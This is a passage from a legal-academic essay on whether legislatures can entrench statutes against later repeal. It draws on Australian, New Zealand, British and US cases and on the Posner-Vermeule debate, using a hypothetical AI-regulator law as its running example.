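In the three cases where judges enforced a restriction, it was binding because of a law that the legislature had not made. Oakley cites commentators who call all three legislatures subordinate for this reason. That description understates the status of the parliaments in *Harris* and *Ranasinghe*, which the courts treated as sovereign. But an outsider had written each parliament's founding document, and a judge could enforce that document without giving one parliament authority over the next. *Trethowan* is closest to the example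 statute because the legislature wrote its own restriction, but it is also the case in which the judges relied most plainly on a British statute.

### A fracking ban in Victoria's constitution

The Australian states still have a higher law of this kind, and Victoria has tried to use it for ordinary policy. In 2017 the state banned fracking, which cracks underground rock to release gas. The Labor government promised at the 2018 election to write the ban into the state constitution. In *Enshrining Victoria's Ban On Fracking Forever* (2021), the Premier of Victoria said the purpose was to make it harder for future Liberal and National governments to reverse the policy. The upper house passed the bill by a special majority on 4 March 2021, according to Victorian Legislation's record of the *Constitution Amendment (Fracking Ban) Bill 2020* (2020).

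Victoria's ban on fracking and coal seam gas mining stayed in the state's mining statute. The debates of the Parliament of Victoria (2020) describe a new section 74D of the constitution, which stops Parliament from altering the two sections that impose the ban unless three-fifths of the members of each house agree. That is 53 of the 88 members of the lower house and 24 of the 40 in the upper house, so 17 upper-house members could block a change.

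Whether the clause binds depends on the Australia Act 1986, which ended Britain's remaining power over the states and replaced the 1865 Act as the source of manner-and-form rules. Section 6 of the 1986 Act, reproduced by the Proportional Representation Society of Australia, applies only to state laws "respecting the constitution, powers or procedure" of the state Parliament. Such a law has no effect unless Parliament passes it in the manner and form that state law requires. *Digging for Trouble* (Piggott-McKellar, 2018) reports that all six state parliaments have entrenched some part of their constitutions, most often by requiring a special majority.

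A bill to allow fracking is about mining and does not change who sits in Parliament, what Parliament may do or how it votes. Section 6 therefore does not appear to apply to it, and a simple majority might be enough to pass it. Members knew of the problem. Fiona Patten, a member of the upper house, said during the debate that "the constitution" in section 6 refers to how Parliament is made up.

Defenders of the clause could reply that section 74D has taken away Parliament's power to legalise fracking, so any bill to legalise it is now a bill about Parliament's powers. But the same argument would work for every subject. A parliament could bring parking fines within section 6 by adding a clause about them, and the section's limiting words would have no effect. The broader principle in *Ranasinghe* does not help the defenders much either, because Victoria's constitution is itself a state Act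 and the legislature can amend most of it by simple majority.

No court seems to have ruled on the clause, but parliamentary officials may enforce it in the meantime. *Amending the Victorian Constitution*, a guide by the Parliament of Victoria, warns that a bill passed without following a required special procedure is void and that nobody may lawfully present it to the Governor. A government with a bare majority would have to persuade parliamentary officials that section 74D was ineffective, or go to court, before issuing a drilling licence.

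### New Zealand's water clause

New Zealand has no higher law like the Australia Act, and its MPs came close to entrenching a policy in 2022. The Labour government was moving water services from local councils to four new bodies, and people worried that a later government would sell them. Cabinet wanted to protect public ownership with the same 75 per cent threshold that protects the voting age. The House's standing orders require an entrenching clause to pass by the same majority it would require for later changes, and the opposition parties, National and ACT, would not vote for it. The Green MP Eugenie Sage then proposed 60 per cent, which Labour and the Greens could reach by themselves. Her proposal passed under urgency on 22 November, by 74 votes to 43.

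Eight constitutional lawyers objected in an open letter that the clause extended entrenchment from constitutional fundamentals to social policy. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister, called the concerns "legitimate", the NZ Herald reported. Within a fortnight ministers were describing the clause as a mistake, and on 6 December the House removed it by 104 votes to 10. The clause never became law, so no court had to consider it.

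The House then tightened its rules. Since August 2023, as the law firm Simpson Grierson explains in *Are we entrenched in our Parliamentary ways?*, MPs may consider an entrenchment proposal only after a select committee has taken public submissions and reported on it, and never under urgency. The committee that recommended the change thought entrenchment should cover only matters "of constitutional importance", but the new rule does not forbid entrenching a policy. Like the US Senate, the House can change its own rules, and it reviews its standing orders every three years, according to RNZ (2023).

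### The electoral provisions that all parties respect

By contrast, every Parliament has followed section 268 of the Electoral Act, which protects the voting age and five other provisions. MPs passed the original version unanimously in 1956, when its drafters thought it had only moral force, and kept it when they rewrote electoral law in 1993. In 1975 the Speaker ruled that an amendment on electoral boundaries had failed, although most members had voted for it, because it fell short of the required 75 per cent.

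Judges have gradually taken the clause more seriously. In *Ngaronoa*, a 2018 challenge to a law that took the vote from prisoners, the government's lawyer conceded that an Act passed in breach of section 268 would have no effect. The Supreme Court observed that the "pendulum has swung in favour of enforceability" but did not need to decide the question, because most of the judges read the section as protecting the minimum voting age and not the other qualifications for voting. For drafters, the case shows that even a court willing to enforce an entrenching clause may read it narrowly.

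Oakley argues that New Zealand's rule of recognition now includes entrenching clauses, but only those that protect representative democracy. She also finds two conventions, meaning rules that politicians treat as binding but courts do not enforce. The first is that entrenchment must concern the working of democracy, and the second is that the parliamentary threshold must be 75 per cent. The evidence for the first is fairly good. In 2016, for example, MPs rejected a bill to entrench public ownership of Kiwibank, a state-owned bank. The evidence for the second is a handful of proposals that copied the figure from the 1956 Act, and Oakley found no record of why anyone chose it.

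The parties probably respect section 268 more because of what it covers than because of how it is worded. Each party expects to be in opposition one day and wants the same voting rules to apply then. A party that thinks an AI regulator is a mistake has no similar reason to protect it.

### The example statute in London, Wellington and Melbourne

Suppose each of these parliaments passed the AI law with the self-covering clause R*, and a bare majority later voted to repeal it.

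In London the repeal would probably stand. No higher law supports R*, so a judge would have to adopt the theory by relying on two judges' remarks in *Jackson*, against contrary remarks by Lord Justice Maugham in 1934 and Lord Justice Laws in *Thoburn*. The law is less certain than it was in Dicey's day, and a government's lawyers might advise it to expect a challenge. Even if a judge accepted R*, the government could still pack the House of Lords, which has no maximum size, but reaching two-thirds of the Commons would be much harder.

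New Zealand's Parliament has one house, so R* would require a two-thirds vote of its members. The clause itself would need 80 votes in a 120-seat House to pass, after a committee hearing. Courts would probably not enforce it, because an AI law is the sort of policy that the water protest was about, and two-thirds is below the conventional threshold. The Speaker might enforce it, though. If a future Speaker followed the 1975 ruling, a repeal bill with 55 per cent support would fail in the House and never reach a court. But the House elects its Speaker, so a determined majority could choose one who disagreed with that ruling.

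Melbourne has the higher law that London and Wellington lack, but that law may not protect P. P regulates companies, so section 6 would not clearly apply to a bill permitting them to release dangerous models. It might well apply to a bill repealing R*, which is a rule about how Parliament votes. A hostile majority would then be safest leaving R* on the statute book and passing a new Act that contradicts P, the reverse of the two-step repeal. Even that Act might be unnecessary if the federal Parliament permitted the releases, since a valid federal law prevails over any state law that conflicts with it.

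## How American courts treat statutes that claim to be permanent

American judges kept the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors, but rested it on different grounds from Blackstone's. He reasoned that Parliament has no superior. That reason does not apply to Congress, which is subject to the Constitution, and courts refuse to enforce statutes that conflict with the Constitution.

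One argument against entrenchment is that legislators are agents. In *Temporal Limits on Lawmaking Powers*, Eule contrasts the Septennial Act, by which British MPs lengthened their own terms, with James Madison's view that American representatives hold office for a limited period and have no licence to extend it. They act for the people under a commission limited in both time and scope. On this view, a Congress that binds the next one is using its power after its commission has expired. The argument is incomplete, because a property manager hired for two years can sign a five-year lease if the owner has authorised it. Whether Congress can bind its successors therefore depends on what the Constitution authorises, and the Constitution has no express rule about entrenching statutes.

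The other ground is that a written constitution creates two ranks of law. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall contrasted the Constitution with an ordinary statute, which the legislature can alter whenever it pleases. Sanders (2021) writes in *State Con Law Case of the Week* that because the people are sovereign in America, a legislature can bind its successors only together with the people, through a constitutional amendment. If R* were valid, a bare majority of Congress could give the AI law much of an amendment's protection without the two-thirds votes and ratification by three-quarters of the states that an amendment normally needs. This seems the better of the two arguments, although Posner and Vermeule think no rationale for the rule succeeds.

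### A county seat and a park

In 1846 the Ohio legislature created Mahoning County, with its seat at the town of Canfield. The Act required the townspeople to donate a plot of land and promise $5,000 towards public buildings before the seat would count as "permanently established" there. They gave the land and built a courthouse costing more than $10,000. In 1874 a later legislature voted to move the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters agreed and Youngstown's citizens provided buildings worth at least $100,000. The voters agreed, and Canfield residents sued. Future president James A. Garfield represented them in the US Supreme Court, arguing that the 1846 Act was a contract, which the Constitution forbids a state to impair.

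The residents lost in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) on two grounds. First, the Court held that a state cannot make a binding contract about a "governmental subject" such as the location of its courts. Justice Swayne wrote that successive legislatures stand on "a footing of perfect equality" over such subjects, and that each must be able to do what the circumstances of its own time require. Second, the Court held that Ohio had kept its promise even if there was a contract, because it had permanently established the county seat at Canfield when it put the seat there intending it to remain. A person who settles in a town meaning to stay likewise has a permanent residence there, and may still move away later.

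Either ground was enough to defeat the residents, so the passage on equality is more than a passing remark. But the Court was deciding whether Ohio had made a contract, under a constitutional clause that limits the states, not Congress. The opinion also gives a reason, missing from Blackstone's argument, to prefer the later of two equal legislatures: laws must respond to new circumstances, and only the later legislature knows what they are.

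The second case concerned a federal Act of 1890 that "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington as Rock Creek Park and charged neighbouring landowners for the benefit of living beside it. A later Congress ordered the city to build a fire station in the park. The neighbours argued that they had paid for a perpetual park and that the government was taking their property without compensation. Two lower courts agreed.

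In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the 1890 Act gave the neighbours no property right in the park's continued existence. Courts read a statute narrowly when someone claims that it created private rights against the government, and this one contained no promise to the neighbours. Justice Stone added that anyone putting a value on the park's benefit should have allowed for the possibility that Congress would change its mind.

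Lawyers usually quote a different sentence, in which Stone wrote that the dedication expressed only one Congress's will, which "does not impose itself upon those to follow". He had just found that the 1890 Congress never tried to give up its power to change the policy, so he did not need to decide whether such an attempt would have worked. Posner and Vermeule distinguish the two cases the same way, saying that the Court rejected entrenchment on the merits in *Newton* but avoided the question in *Reichelderfer* by interpreting the statute.

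Neither statute contained a repeal clause. The cases show that words such as "permanently" and "perpetually" do not protect a policy, but the rulings do not directly settle what a court would do with R*.

### The rule in state courts

State judges often treat the principle that one legislature cannot bind its successors as too well settled to need an argument. In 1932 a California court sentenced Gilbert Collie to death for murder. Two years later Governor Rolph reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, on condition that Collie never receive parole. Collie challenged the condition in *In re Collie* (1952). The California Supreme Court stated the "general rule" about legislatures, listed earlier California cases, and held that a similar rule should apply to governors, so the condition could not stop a later governor from showing more mercy. Collie still lost, because the condition was reasonable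 for Rolph to impose and no later governor had lifted it. The court used the rule about legislatures only as an analogy. Its holding about governors may matter more for AI oversight, since by the same reasoning a chief executive who sets up an AI testing programme by order cannot forbid a successor to cancel it.

*Manigault v. Springs* (1905) came closer to the manner-and-form question. An 1885 South Carolina law barred bills granting private privileges unless the people who would benefit had signed a petition. In 1903 the legislature let certain landowners dam a creek, although no one had filed a petition. Opponents of the dam argued that this made the 1903 Act invalid. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a legislature could repeal, amend or disregard a procedural rule found only in a statute. The Australian judges in *Trethowan* had a higher law that required the legislature to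 follow its own procedures, but South Carolina had no such law.

More than a century later, the same state enacted the closest American equivalent of the example statute, the Heritage Act of 2000. The Act was a compromise that took the Confederate flag down from the State House dome. In return, it prohibited removing war memorials and other monuments on public land and renaming streets and parks that honour historic figures. Under subsection (B), the legislature could amend or repeal "the provisions of this section" only by a two-thirds vote of each house. Those provisions included subsection (B), so it applied to itself, as R* does.

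In *Pinckney v. Peeler* (2021), the South Carolina Supreme Court struck the clause down even though it also applied to itself, holding that the legislature acts by majority vote unless the constitution provides otherwise. The legislature's leaders had argued that the case was premature because nobody had yet tried to repeal the law. The court replied that the clause could discourage members from trying. If so, an invalid repeal clause had served as soft entrenchment for 21 years, but this was the judges' view of how politicians behave, and they cited no abandoned bill.

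The court left the ban on moving monuments in force. The Act had a severability clause, which declares that the legislature would have passed each part even if a court struck down another. The challengers argued that the two-thirds rule had been essential to the bargain. The judges thought that the legislators had included the clause because they knew the rule might be struck down. *SC Supreme Court upholds Heritage Act, but rules vote measure an 'overreach'* reports that the legislature's two top Republicans vowed to keep the protections in place. An AI law that includes R* should also have a severability clause, because otherwise a challenge to R* could invalidate P as well.

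### Clauses that require an express repeal

Congress more often uses a weaker device, the express-repeal clause, which lets a later law override the earlier one by the usual majority, but only if it does so expressly. Some versions also require the later law to cite the earlier one.

| Statute | Subject | What a later law must do to override it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act (1946) | How federal agencies make rules and hold hearings | Override it "expressly" |
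| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president's emergency powers | Refer to the Act and declare that the new law supersedes it |
| Religious Freedom Restoration Act (1993) | Federal burdens on religious practice | Explicitly exclude the Act by referring to it |
| OPEN FOIA Act (2009) | Exceptions to public access to government records | Cite the relevant paragraph of the freedom of information law |

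Nobody has a full count of these provisions. *Dead-Hand Control and "Magical Passwords"*, a post on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, reports that a search of the federal code for one common wording, "specifically cites", found ten. Seven concerned government information, including the CIA's operational files.

Courts first weakened these clauses by reading "expressly" loosely. The government wanted to deport Carlos Marcello for a 1938 marijuana conviction. The officer who heard his case worked under immigration officials responsible for investigating and prosecuting such cases. The Administrative Procedure Act prohibited that arrangement, but the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 allowed it. In setting out its hearing procedure, the 1952 Act called the procedure "sole and exclusive" but did not mention the earlier Act. Early drafts had named the earlier Act, but Congress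 dropped the reference without explanation.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 said that later laws could modify it only expressly. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), the Supreme Court held that a 1952 immigration law was express enough to exempt deportation hearings from the Act, though it did not mention the Act by name. The majority wrote that courts should not lightly presume an exemption, but that Congress did not have to use "magical passwords" to create one. Justice Black dissented, pointing out that Congress had exempted deportation hearings from the Act by name in a 1950 spending law. His reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "expressly". The majority's reading let the Court apply the 1952 law without holding the 1946 clause invalid.

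Fifty years later, in *Lockhart v. United States* (2005), the Court again avoided the question. The government had taken money from James Lockhart's Social Security payments to recover his unpaid student loans. A clause in the Social Security Act protected those payments from any later law that did not expressly refer to it. The justices ruled unanimously for the government because a 1996 law had made that reference, so they did not need to decide what would have happened without it. Justice Scalia wrote separately that such clauses do not bind at all, and that a later statute governs whenever it plainly contradicts an earlier one, whatever words it uses. He added that whether staying silent on the issue would be more respectful of Congress depended on whether one meant the Congress that passed the clause or the later one it was meant to constrain.

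Scalia wrote only for himself, but the rest of the Court took the same position in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). Under an 1871 statute, a new criminal law does not reduce the penalties for earlier crimes unless it "shall so expressly provide". In 2010 Congress shortened the minimum sentences for many crack cocaine offences but did not state whether the change covered people who had already offended and were still awaiting sentence. Edward Dorsey had sold 5.5 grams in 2008. A month after the new law took effect, a judge gave him the old ten-year minimum, although the new law set no minimum for that amount.

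Dorsey won by five votes to four. Justice Breyer wrote for the majority that one Congress cannot bind a later one, which may repeal an earlier statute or exempt a new law from it "either expressly or by implication as it chooses". He treated the 1871 clause as only a "background principle of interpretation", so judges needed a clear indication of what Congress wanted, and the majority found one in the sentencing system as a whole. The four dissenters did not think the indication was clear enough. Scalia's dissent nevertheless accepted that a later law could repeal the express-statement requirement by implication, so all nine justices agreed on that point. The point also mattered to the result, because Dorsey would have lost if the 1871 clause had required express words. That makes *Dorsey* better authority against entrenchment in federal statutes than the much-quoted line in *Reichelderfer*.

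### What is left of these clauses

Courts already presume that Congress does not repeal laws by implication, and Scalia suspected in *Lockhart* that an express-repeal clause adds little or nothing to that presumption. Two appeals court decisions from December 2020, compared in the Notice & Comment post, suggest that such a clause can add something. Every year for about a decade, Congress had attached a rider to a spending law to stop the federal firearms agency from disclosing its data on gun sales. After 2009, such a rider had to cite the freedom of information law to create an exception to it. Congress kept using nearly the same words, without the citation.

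The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the later riders did not create an exception, noting that the Supreme Court is especially reluctant to find that a spending rider has implicitly repealed another law. In dissent, Judge Bumatay argued that under the Constitution a bill becomes law by passing both houses and going to the president, and that one Congress cannot add a step for the next. Within weeks, the Second Circuit, in New York, reached the opposite result from the majority. It relied on *Dorsey* and on the fact that Congress was re-enacting a long-standing exception, but said that the 2009 clause could still guide how courts read more ambiguous laws.

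The post defends the clauses against Bumatay's argument on the grounds that they leave a simple majority free to legislate as it likes and ensure that members know which law they are cutting back. Judges also impose their own clear-statement rules, which burden Congress at least as much. This defense is persuasive for a clause that works as a presumption, but it would not justify enforcing the clause against a later law whose meaning is plain, and after *Dorsey* a federal court should not do so.

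### An express-repeal clause in the AI law

A federal court would very probably refuse to enforce R*, the example statute's two-thirds rule, because if Congress cannot make its successors use a particular word, it can hardly make them find a two-thirds majority. Calling the regulator permanent would not help either. *Newton* describes a state legislature's power over the existence, duties and pay of public offices as absolute, and nothing in the case suggests that Congress has less power over an agency it created.

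Suppose the drafters replace R* with E: "A later law limits P, the regulator's powers or the definition of 'model' only if it cites this section and states that it does so." We can test E against three later laws.

1. In 2029 Congress tells the Commerce Department to "speed the release of American AI models". Nobody was thinking about P. A court can read the two laws together, so that the department speeds up the release of models the regulator has not found dangerous. E supports that reading, although the ordinary presumption against implied repeal might lead to it anyway.
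2. In 2030 a sentence deep in a spending bill provides that developers "need no federal approval to release a model". This could mean that Congress has abolished only routine licensing, or that it has removed the regulator's power to block a release. E is most useful here, because the doubt gives a court room to protect P, as the Ninth Circuit protected the freedom of information law. If the sentence read "developers may release any model, however dangerous", the conflict would be plain and P would lose.
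3. In 2031 a new majority passes a bill that cites the section and repeals P. This satisfies E completely, and 51 per cent is enough.

E might also have some effect before a bill passes. Staff drafting a rider would have a reason to name the AI law, and a member who searched the bill for that name would find the rider. This was Senator Patrick Leahy's purpose for the 2009 clause, which became law as one section of a Homeland Security spending Act. He complained that new secrecy provisions lay "buried within a few lines" of long bills.

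E would not cover some of the evasions described earlier. A Congress that gave the regulator too little money to test models would not be limiting P or the regulator's legal powers, so it would have no reason to cite the section.

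## Should legislatures be allowed to bind their successors?

After *Dorsey*, a federal court would almost certainly let a bare majority of Congress repeal the example statute, even though R*, the repeal clause that also covers itself, demands two-thirds. Whether the later Congress *ought* to be free to do this is a separate question. Posner and Vermeule think it should not be. They find no sound basis for the rule against entrenchment in the Constitution, in democratic theory or in economics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

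1. Nothing in the Constitution forbids one Congress to bind the next.
2. Ordinary laws already burden later legislatures, and nobody thinks this makes them invalid.
3. The power to make lasting commitments is useful.
4. Therefore a legislature should be free to entrench a law, as long as the law breaks no other constitutional rule.

### The three premises

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted". Posner and Vermeule read these words as separating the work of Congress from that of the president and the courts, not as dividing power between the Congress of 2027 and the Congress of 2031. The framers knew the old English maxims about what legislatures may do. They wrote some of them into the text, such as the ban on punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time, but left out the maxim against binding successors.

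Doran thinks this argument from silence is weak. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, so someone defending entrenchment must show both that the Constitution doesn't ban it and that it gives Congress the power to do it. Posner and Vermeule rely on the clause that lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers. The Supreme Court has read "necessary" since 1819 to mean something close to "useful", and an AI law that developers expect to last might well be more useful than one they expect to disappear. It is less clear whether such a law would also be "proper". Posner and Vermeule think the word adds no separate limit, but a judge who believed in the rule against entrenchment could easily disagree.

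Both sides cite James Madison. In a 1790 letter to Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after nineteen years, Madison distinguished three kinds of law: constitutions, laws that the legislature could not revoke at will, and ordinary laws. Posner and Vermeule take the second kind as evidence that he accepted entrenchment. In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), the law professors Rappaport and McGinnis use other early comments by Madison to argue that the framers adopted the traditional rule against entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule also find something self-defeating in any appeal to tradition here, because a legislature would have to follow the practice of earlier legislatures in order to prove that earlier legislatures cannot bind it.

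To support the second premise, Posner and Vermeule return to their example of a ban on bicycles in the park. One legislature bans bicycles and requires a two-thirds vote for repeal. Another replaces the smooth paths with gravel. Years later, a majority wants to allow cycling again, but in the first park it lacks the votes, and in the second it is unwilling to pay for new concrete. Posner and Vermeule see no difference in principle, because in each case the earlier legislature made it too difficult for the later majority to get what it wants. Even Eule, who opposed entrenchment, conceded in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate* that all legislation binds the future to some degree. If Congress refuses to fund the development of nuclear weapons, a later Congress that wants them can reverse the decision but cannot recover the lost years.

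Posner and Vermeule also compare entrenchment to sunset clauses, which stop a later Congress from keeping a law by doing nothing. A critic might reply that a Congress has a right to get its way by passing a law, but not by doing nothing. They answer that this assumes what the critic has to prove, which is that every Congress has a right to get its way by passing a law.

The third premise covers more than cheaper government borrowing. Members of Congress once agreed that some military bases had to close, but each expected to give in to local pressure if the list included a base back home. So they gave the power to choose the bases to a body outside Congress. That was only a weak form of entrenchment, since a majority could have taken that power back.

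Posner and Vermeule also imagine a Congress that wants to convince foreign adversaries that the country will stay strong. It could require a two-thirds vote to cut a large military budget, or it could station troops abroad and rely on the political difficulty of bringing them home. A later majority might prefer the protected budget, but without the power to entrench, Congress can offer only the troops. Similarly, a Congress that wanted AI developers to spend heavily on testing laboratories, but could not promise that the rules would last, might make a clumsier commitment, such as paying for the laboratories itself.

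### The objections and their answers

The oldest objection to entrenchment is that successive legislatures have equal authority. Posner and Vermeule reply that a rule letting *every* legislature bind its successors would also treat them equally. Earlier legislatures would have more influence in practice, but they always do, because they start with fewer existing laws to work around. The nineteenth-century jurist Thomas Cooley feared that one subject after another would pass out of later legislatures' control. Posner and Vermeule think he overlooked the new subjects that keep arising. AI is such a subject, but Cooley's worry still partly applies, because the first Congress to pass a major AI law could bind later ones on the whole subject when legislators knew least about it.

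Another objection comes from Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), a post on a blog about congressional procedure, quotes McGinnis and Rappaport's 1995 version of it. They argued that if the Senate could adopt a binding rule against tax increases, the rule would work exactly like a constitutional ban on them, and Congress cannot amend the Constitution by itself. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute differs from a constitutional amendment because it cannot enlarge the powers of Congress or abolish free speech, and an amendment can override it. They add that Article V protects each state's equal vote in the Senate, so the framers were not hostile to binding the future.

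This answer identifies real differences, but the worry remains that R* would give a law much of an amendment's protection even though the law would be far easier to pass. A legislature with both options would therefore rarely choose the amendment.

Eule's agency theory treats legislators as agents whose authority ends at the next election. Posner and Vermeule compare Congress with a company's board, which can sign a contract that outlasts the directors. Eule had already argued that boards have this power because shareholders intend them to have it, and that voters do not intend the same for Congress. Posner and Vermeule find no evidence for that claim about voters, who presumably want Congress to be able to do things with lasting effects.

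Posner and Vermeule then consider a better distinction between corporate contracts and entrenched statutes. People who buy shares later do so voluntarily, at a price that reflects the company's existing contracts, but nobody chooses to be born under an entrenched statute. Posner and Vermeule dismiss this distinction because ordinary statutes also bind people who never consented to them. They seem to dismiss it too quickly, since a generation that dislikes an ordinary statute can repeal it once it has a majority.

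Eule acknowledged a difficulty in his own theory. If agents with a limited mandate cannot bind the future, it is not obvious how the delegates who ratified the Constitution could. Noah Webster, later famous for his dictionary, raised this problem at the time, pointing out that conventions usually consisted of the same sort of men as legislatures, "neither wiser nor better". Eule noted that voters elected the ratifying conventions to entrench a constitution, but he thought this illustrated the distinction between conventions and legislatures without fully explaining it.

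Other critics appeal more directly to majority rule. Posner and Vermeule reply that a legislature may have no stable majority view. With three options, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, so the result depends on who controls the order of voting. Doran adds that the framers followed majority rule in some places and obstructed it in others, most obviously in the Senate, so a general appeal to majorities does little to settle the question. Both points are sound, but shifting majorities are less of a problem when the only choice is to keep or repeal a law.

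Another objection is that interest groups would pay more for a favour that the next Congress could not take away. Posner and Vermeule expect these groups to spend less afterwards, because they would no longer have to defend the favour every year, so total spending on lobbying might not rise. Even so, a bad law does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose that developers persuaded one Congress to pass a law reading "No public body may require approval for the release of an AI model", with R* attached. Then 34 senators could block any system of AI oversight, however strongly the rest of the country had come to want one. Anyone who hopes to use R* for an AI regulator therefore has to accept that opponents of regulation could use it first.

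The last objection is that entrenchment wastes what people learn after a law has passed. Posner and Vermeule accept that this is a drawback, but think it varies from law to law and must be weighed against the benefits of commitment. Critics also fear that a reckless majority would entrench something disastrous. Posner and Vermeule reply that a reckless majority can already abolish the army or give away the treasury. If the risk of abuse were enough to deny Congress a power, Congress could not have the power to tax. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ban entrenchment merely because it could go wrong. It is less convincing where the harm comes slowly and a later majority could have stopped it partway, because R* would take away that chance.

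### Who would enforce the commitment

Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that Posner and Vermeule's case for entrenchment is incoherent, both as law and as policy, because they do not say whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute. Their own example of government debt suggests why enforcement matters. A lender will accept a lower interest rate only if somebody can stop the next government from defaulting. If the courts will not enforce the statute, the lender has to rely on the next legislature, the body it was worried about.

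Posner and Vermeule argue that a rule can bind without a judge to apply it, so a statute that broke an earlier entrenchment would be unlawful even if no court could say so. Legislators do sometimes obey such rules on their own, as with the US Senate's supermajority rule for ending debate and New Zealand's protected electoral provisions. But those rules help whichever party is in the minority, and a clause protecting an AI regulator would not, so Sterk's objection applies fully to R*. Sterk also thinks entrenchment is unfair to later generations and invites abuse by special interests, and he prefers arrangements that let future legislatures adjust the law.

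In *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) use the constitutional text to defend the traditional rule. They call Article I's provision that "Each House may determine the Rules of its Proceedings" the best textual ground against entrenchment. In Doran's account of their argument, the clause gives each Congress full authority over how it passes laws. If an earlier Congress could require a two-thirds vote for a repeal, a later Congress would have less than full authority.

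Doran thinks this is circular. The clause could mean that each house makes rules only for its own term, or that each house may make rules that last beyond it. R* takes power from Congress Two on the first reading, while a ban on R* takes power from Congress One on the second. The wording favours neither reading, and Chemerinsky himself had written in an earlier article that the clause did not address timing.

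Roberts and Chemerinsky also oppose entrenchment on policy grounds. They fear what a "temporary radical majority" could do with a power to entrench, and they think each legislature should reconsider which policies the country needs as conditions and public opinion change. This argument does not depend on what the clause means and is probably the stronger part of their case.

Doran rejects Roberts and Chemerinsky's reading of the clause but uses the same clause to reach a similar result. They hold that hard entrenchment is invalid, while he holds that in Congress it would have no effect, whether or not it is valid. Suppose that 51 per cent of each house votes to repeal the AI law, both houses record the bill as passed, and the president signs it. Each house is the final judge of its own procedure, so no one outside it can rule that the vote fell short. R* would therefore bind the later Congress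 only if that Congress chose to be bound.

The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *United States v. Ballin* (1892), which Doran cites. The Court described each house's power over its rules as absolute, within three limits. A rule may not ignore a constitutional restraint or violate fundamental rights, and it must be reasonably related to its purpose. None of these limits would stop a house from disregarding R*.

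Doran's argument shows that the repeal properly became an Act of Congress, but it does not quite establish that hard entrenchment is impossible. Posner and Vermeule distinguish between passing a statute correctly and giving it legal force. Congress can follow every procedural step and still pass an Act that the courts refuse to apply because it restricts free speech. If a developer releases a dangerous model in reliance on the repeal, and the regulator sues under P, the original prohibition, the judge must decide which of two properly passed Acts prevails. The last-in-time rule answers that question, rather than each house's control of its own procedure, and it is the rule that Posner and Vermeule want to change. So Doran is right about what would happen today, but the outcome depends on the courts' preference for the later statute as well as on Congress's power over its rules.

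### Requiring the same majority to pass and to repeal

Rappaport and McGinnis agree that a statute like R* is unconstitutional. They object that it would let Congress, in effect, amend the Constitution by majority vote. But they do not think all entrenchment is bad policy. They would presume it desirable only if it is symmetric, meaning that passing a law takes the same supermajority as repealing it.

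With every member voting, the AI law could have three different levels of protection:

| Kind of law | Votes to pass it | Votes to repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 218 representatives, 51 senators | 218 representatives, 51 senators |
| Entrenched by a bare majority | 218 representatives, 51 senators | 290 representatives, 67 senators |
| Symmetrically entrenched | 290 representatives, 67 senators | 290 representatives, 67 senators |

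Suppose the House passes the AI law, with R*, by 222 votes to 213, or 51 per cent. After the next election, 289 members want to repeal it, 67 more than voted to pass it, but they fall one vote short.

Under a symmetric rule, the same 222 members could pass P as an ordinary law but could not attach R* to it. Attaching R* would take 68 more votes, and to win them the members would probably have to give up the parts of the bill that only their own side liked. Rappaport and McGinnis therefore expect the higher threshold to produce better laws. This expected improvement compensates for the danger of making the laws hard to repeal, but it is absent when a bare majority entrenches its own preferences.

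New Zealand's House has a symmetric rule like this, and Labour and the Greens met it for their water clause by setting the threshold at 60 per cent, which they could reach on their own. A symmetric rule therefore ensures broad agreement only if the threshold is higher than one side can reach alone, even after a good election. In Congress, two-thirds of both houses would normally be high enough.

A president who supports the AI law can already veto its repeal, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override. R* would therefore add protection mainly when the president also opposes the law, which is when its defenders would most need it.

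### Switching costs

*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) offers an explanation for why people who value stable law might need a supermajority rule when they could simply vote against changes. When a law changes, everyone has to adapt, including those who opposed the change, but the majority considers only its own burden of adapting and ignores the minority's. This explanation does not depend on voters being rash or a minority having unusually strong feelings.

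In a hypothetical vote, 100 people decide on new rules for testing AI models. The rules would leave each supporter better off by 6 and each opponent worse off by 6, but adapting to them would also take 2 from everyone. Each supporter would therefore gain 4, and each opponent would lose 8.

| Vote | Supporters' total gain | Opponents' total loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 204 | 392 | −188 |
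| 66 to 34 | 264 | 272 | −8 |
| 67 to 33 | 268 | 264 | +4 |

Under majority rule the change passes with 51 votes and leaves the group much worse off. A two-thirds rule would block it until it did more good than harm. If each supporter gains *b* from the policy, each opponent loses *b*, and everyone loses *c* in adapting, the change breaks even when the share in favour is ½ + *c*/(2*b*). When *c* is zero, this share is one half, so majority rule is best. In the example it is two-thirds. The case for entrenchment gets stronger as the loss from adapting increases.

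Bargaining could solve the same problem. At 51 to 49, the opponents would lose 392 and the supporters would gain 204, so the opponents could offer the supporters 300 to drop the proposal, leaving both sides better off. Gilbert regards entrenchment as a second-best solution for cases where such deals are too hard to arrange. A national law on AI looks like one of those cases, because it would affect millions of people.

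The argument offers weaker support for AI oversight when some people care much more than others. Cooter and Gilbert (2022) show in *Public Law and Economics* that entrenchment can raise total welfare if it protects a law favouring a minority with a great deal at stake, and can lower welfare if it protects a law that harms such a minority. Developers could describe themselves as the second kind of minority. The regulator's supporters would answer that a dangerous model could harm the public far more than delay harms a developer. The effect on welfare depends on the relative size of these harms, which the economic theory cannot estimate.

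### Why entrenched law changes in small steps

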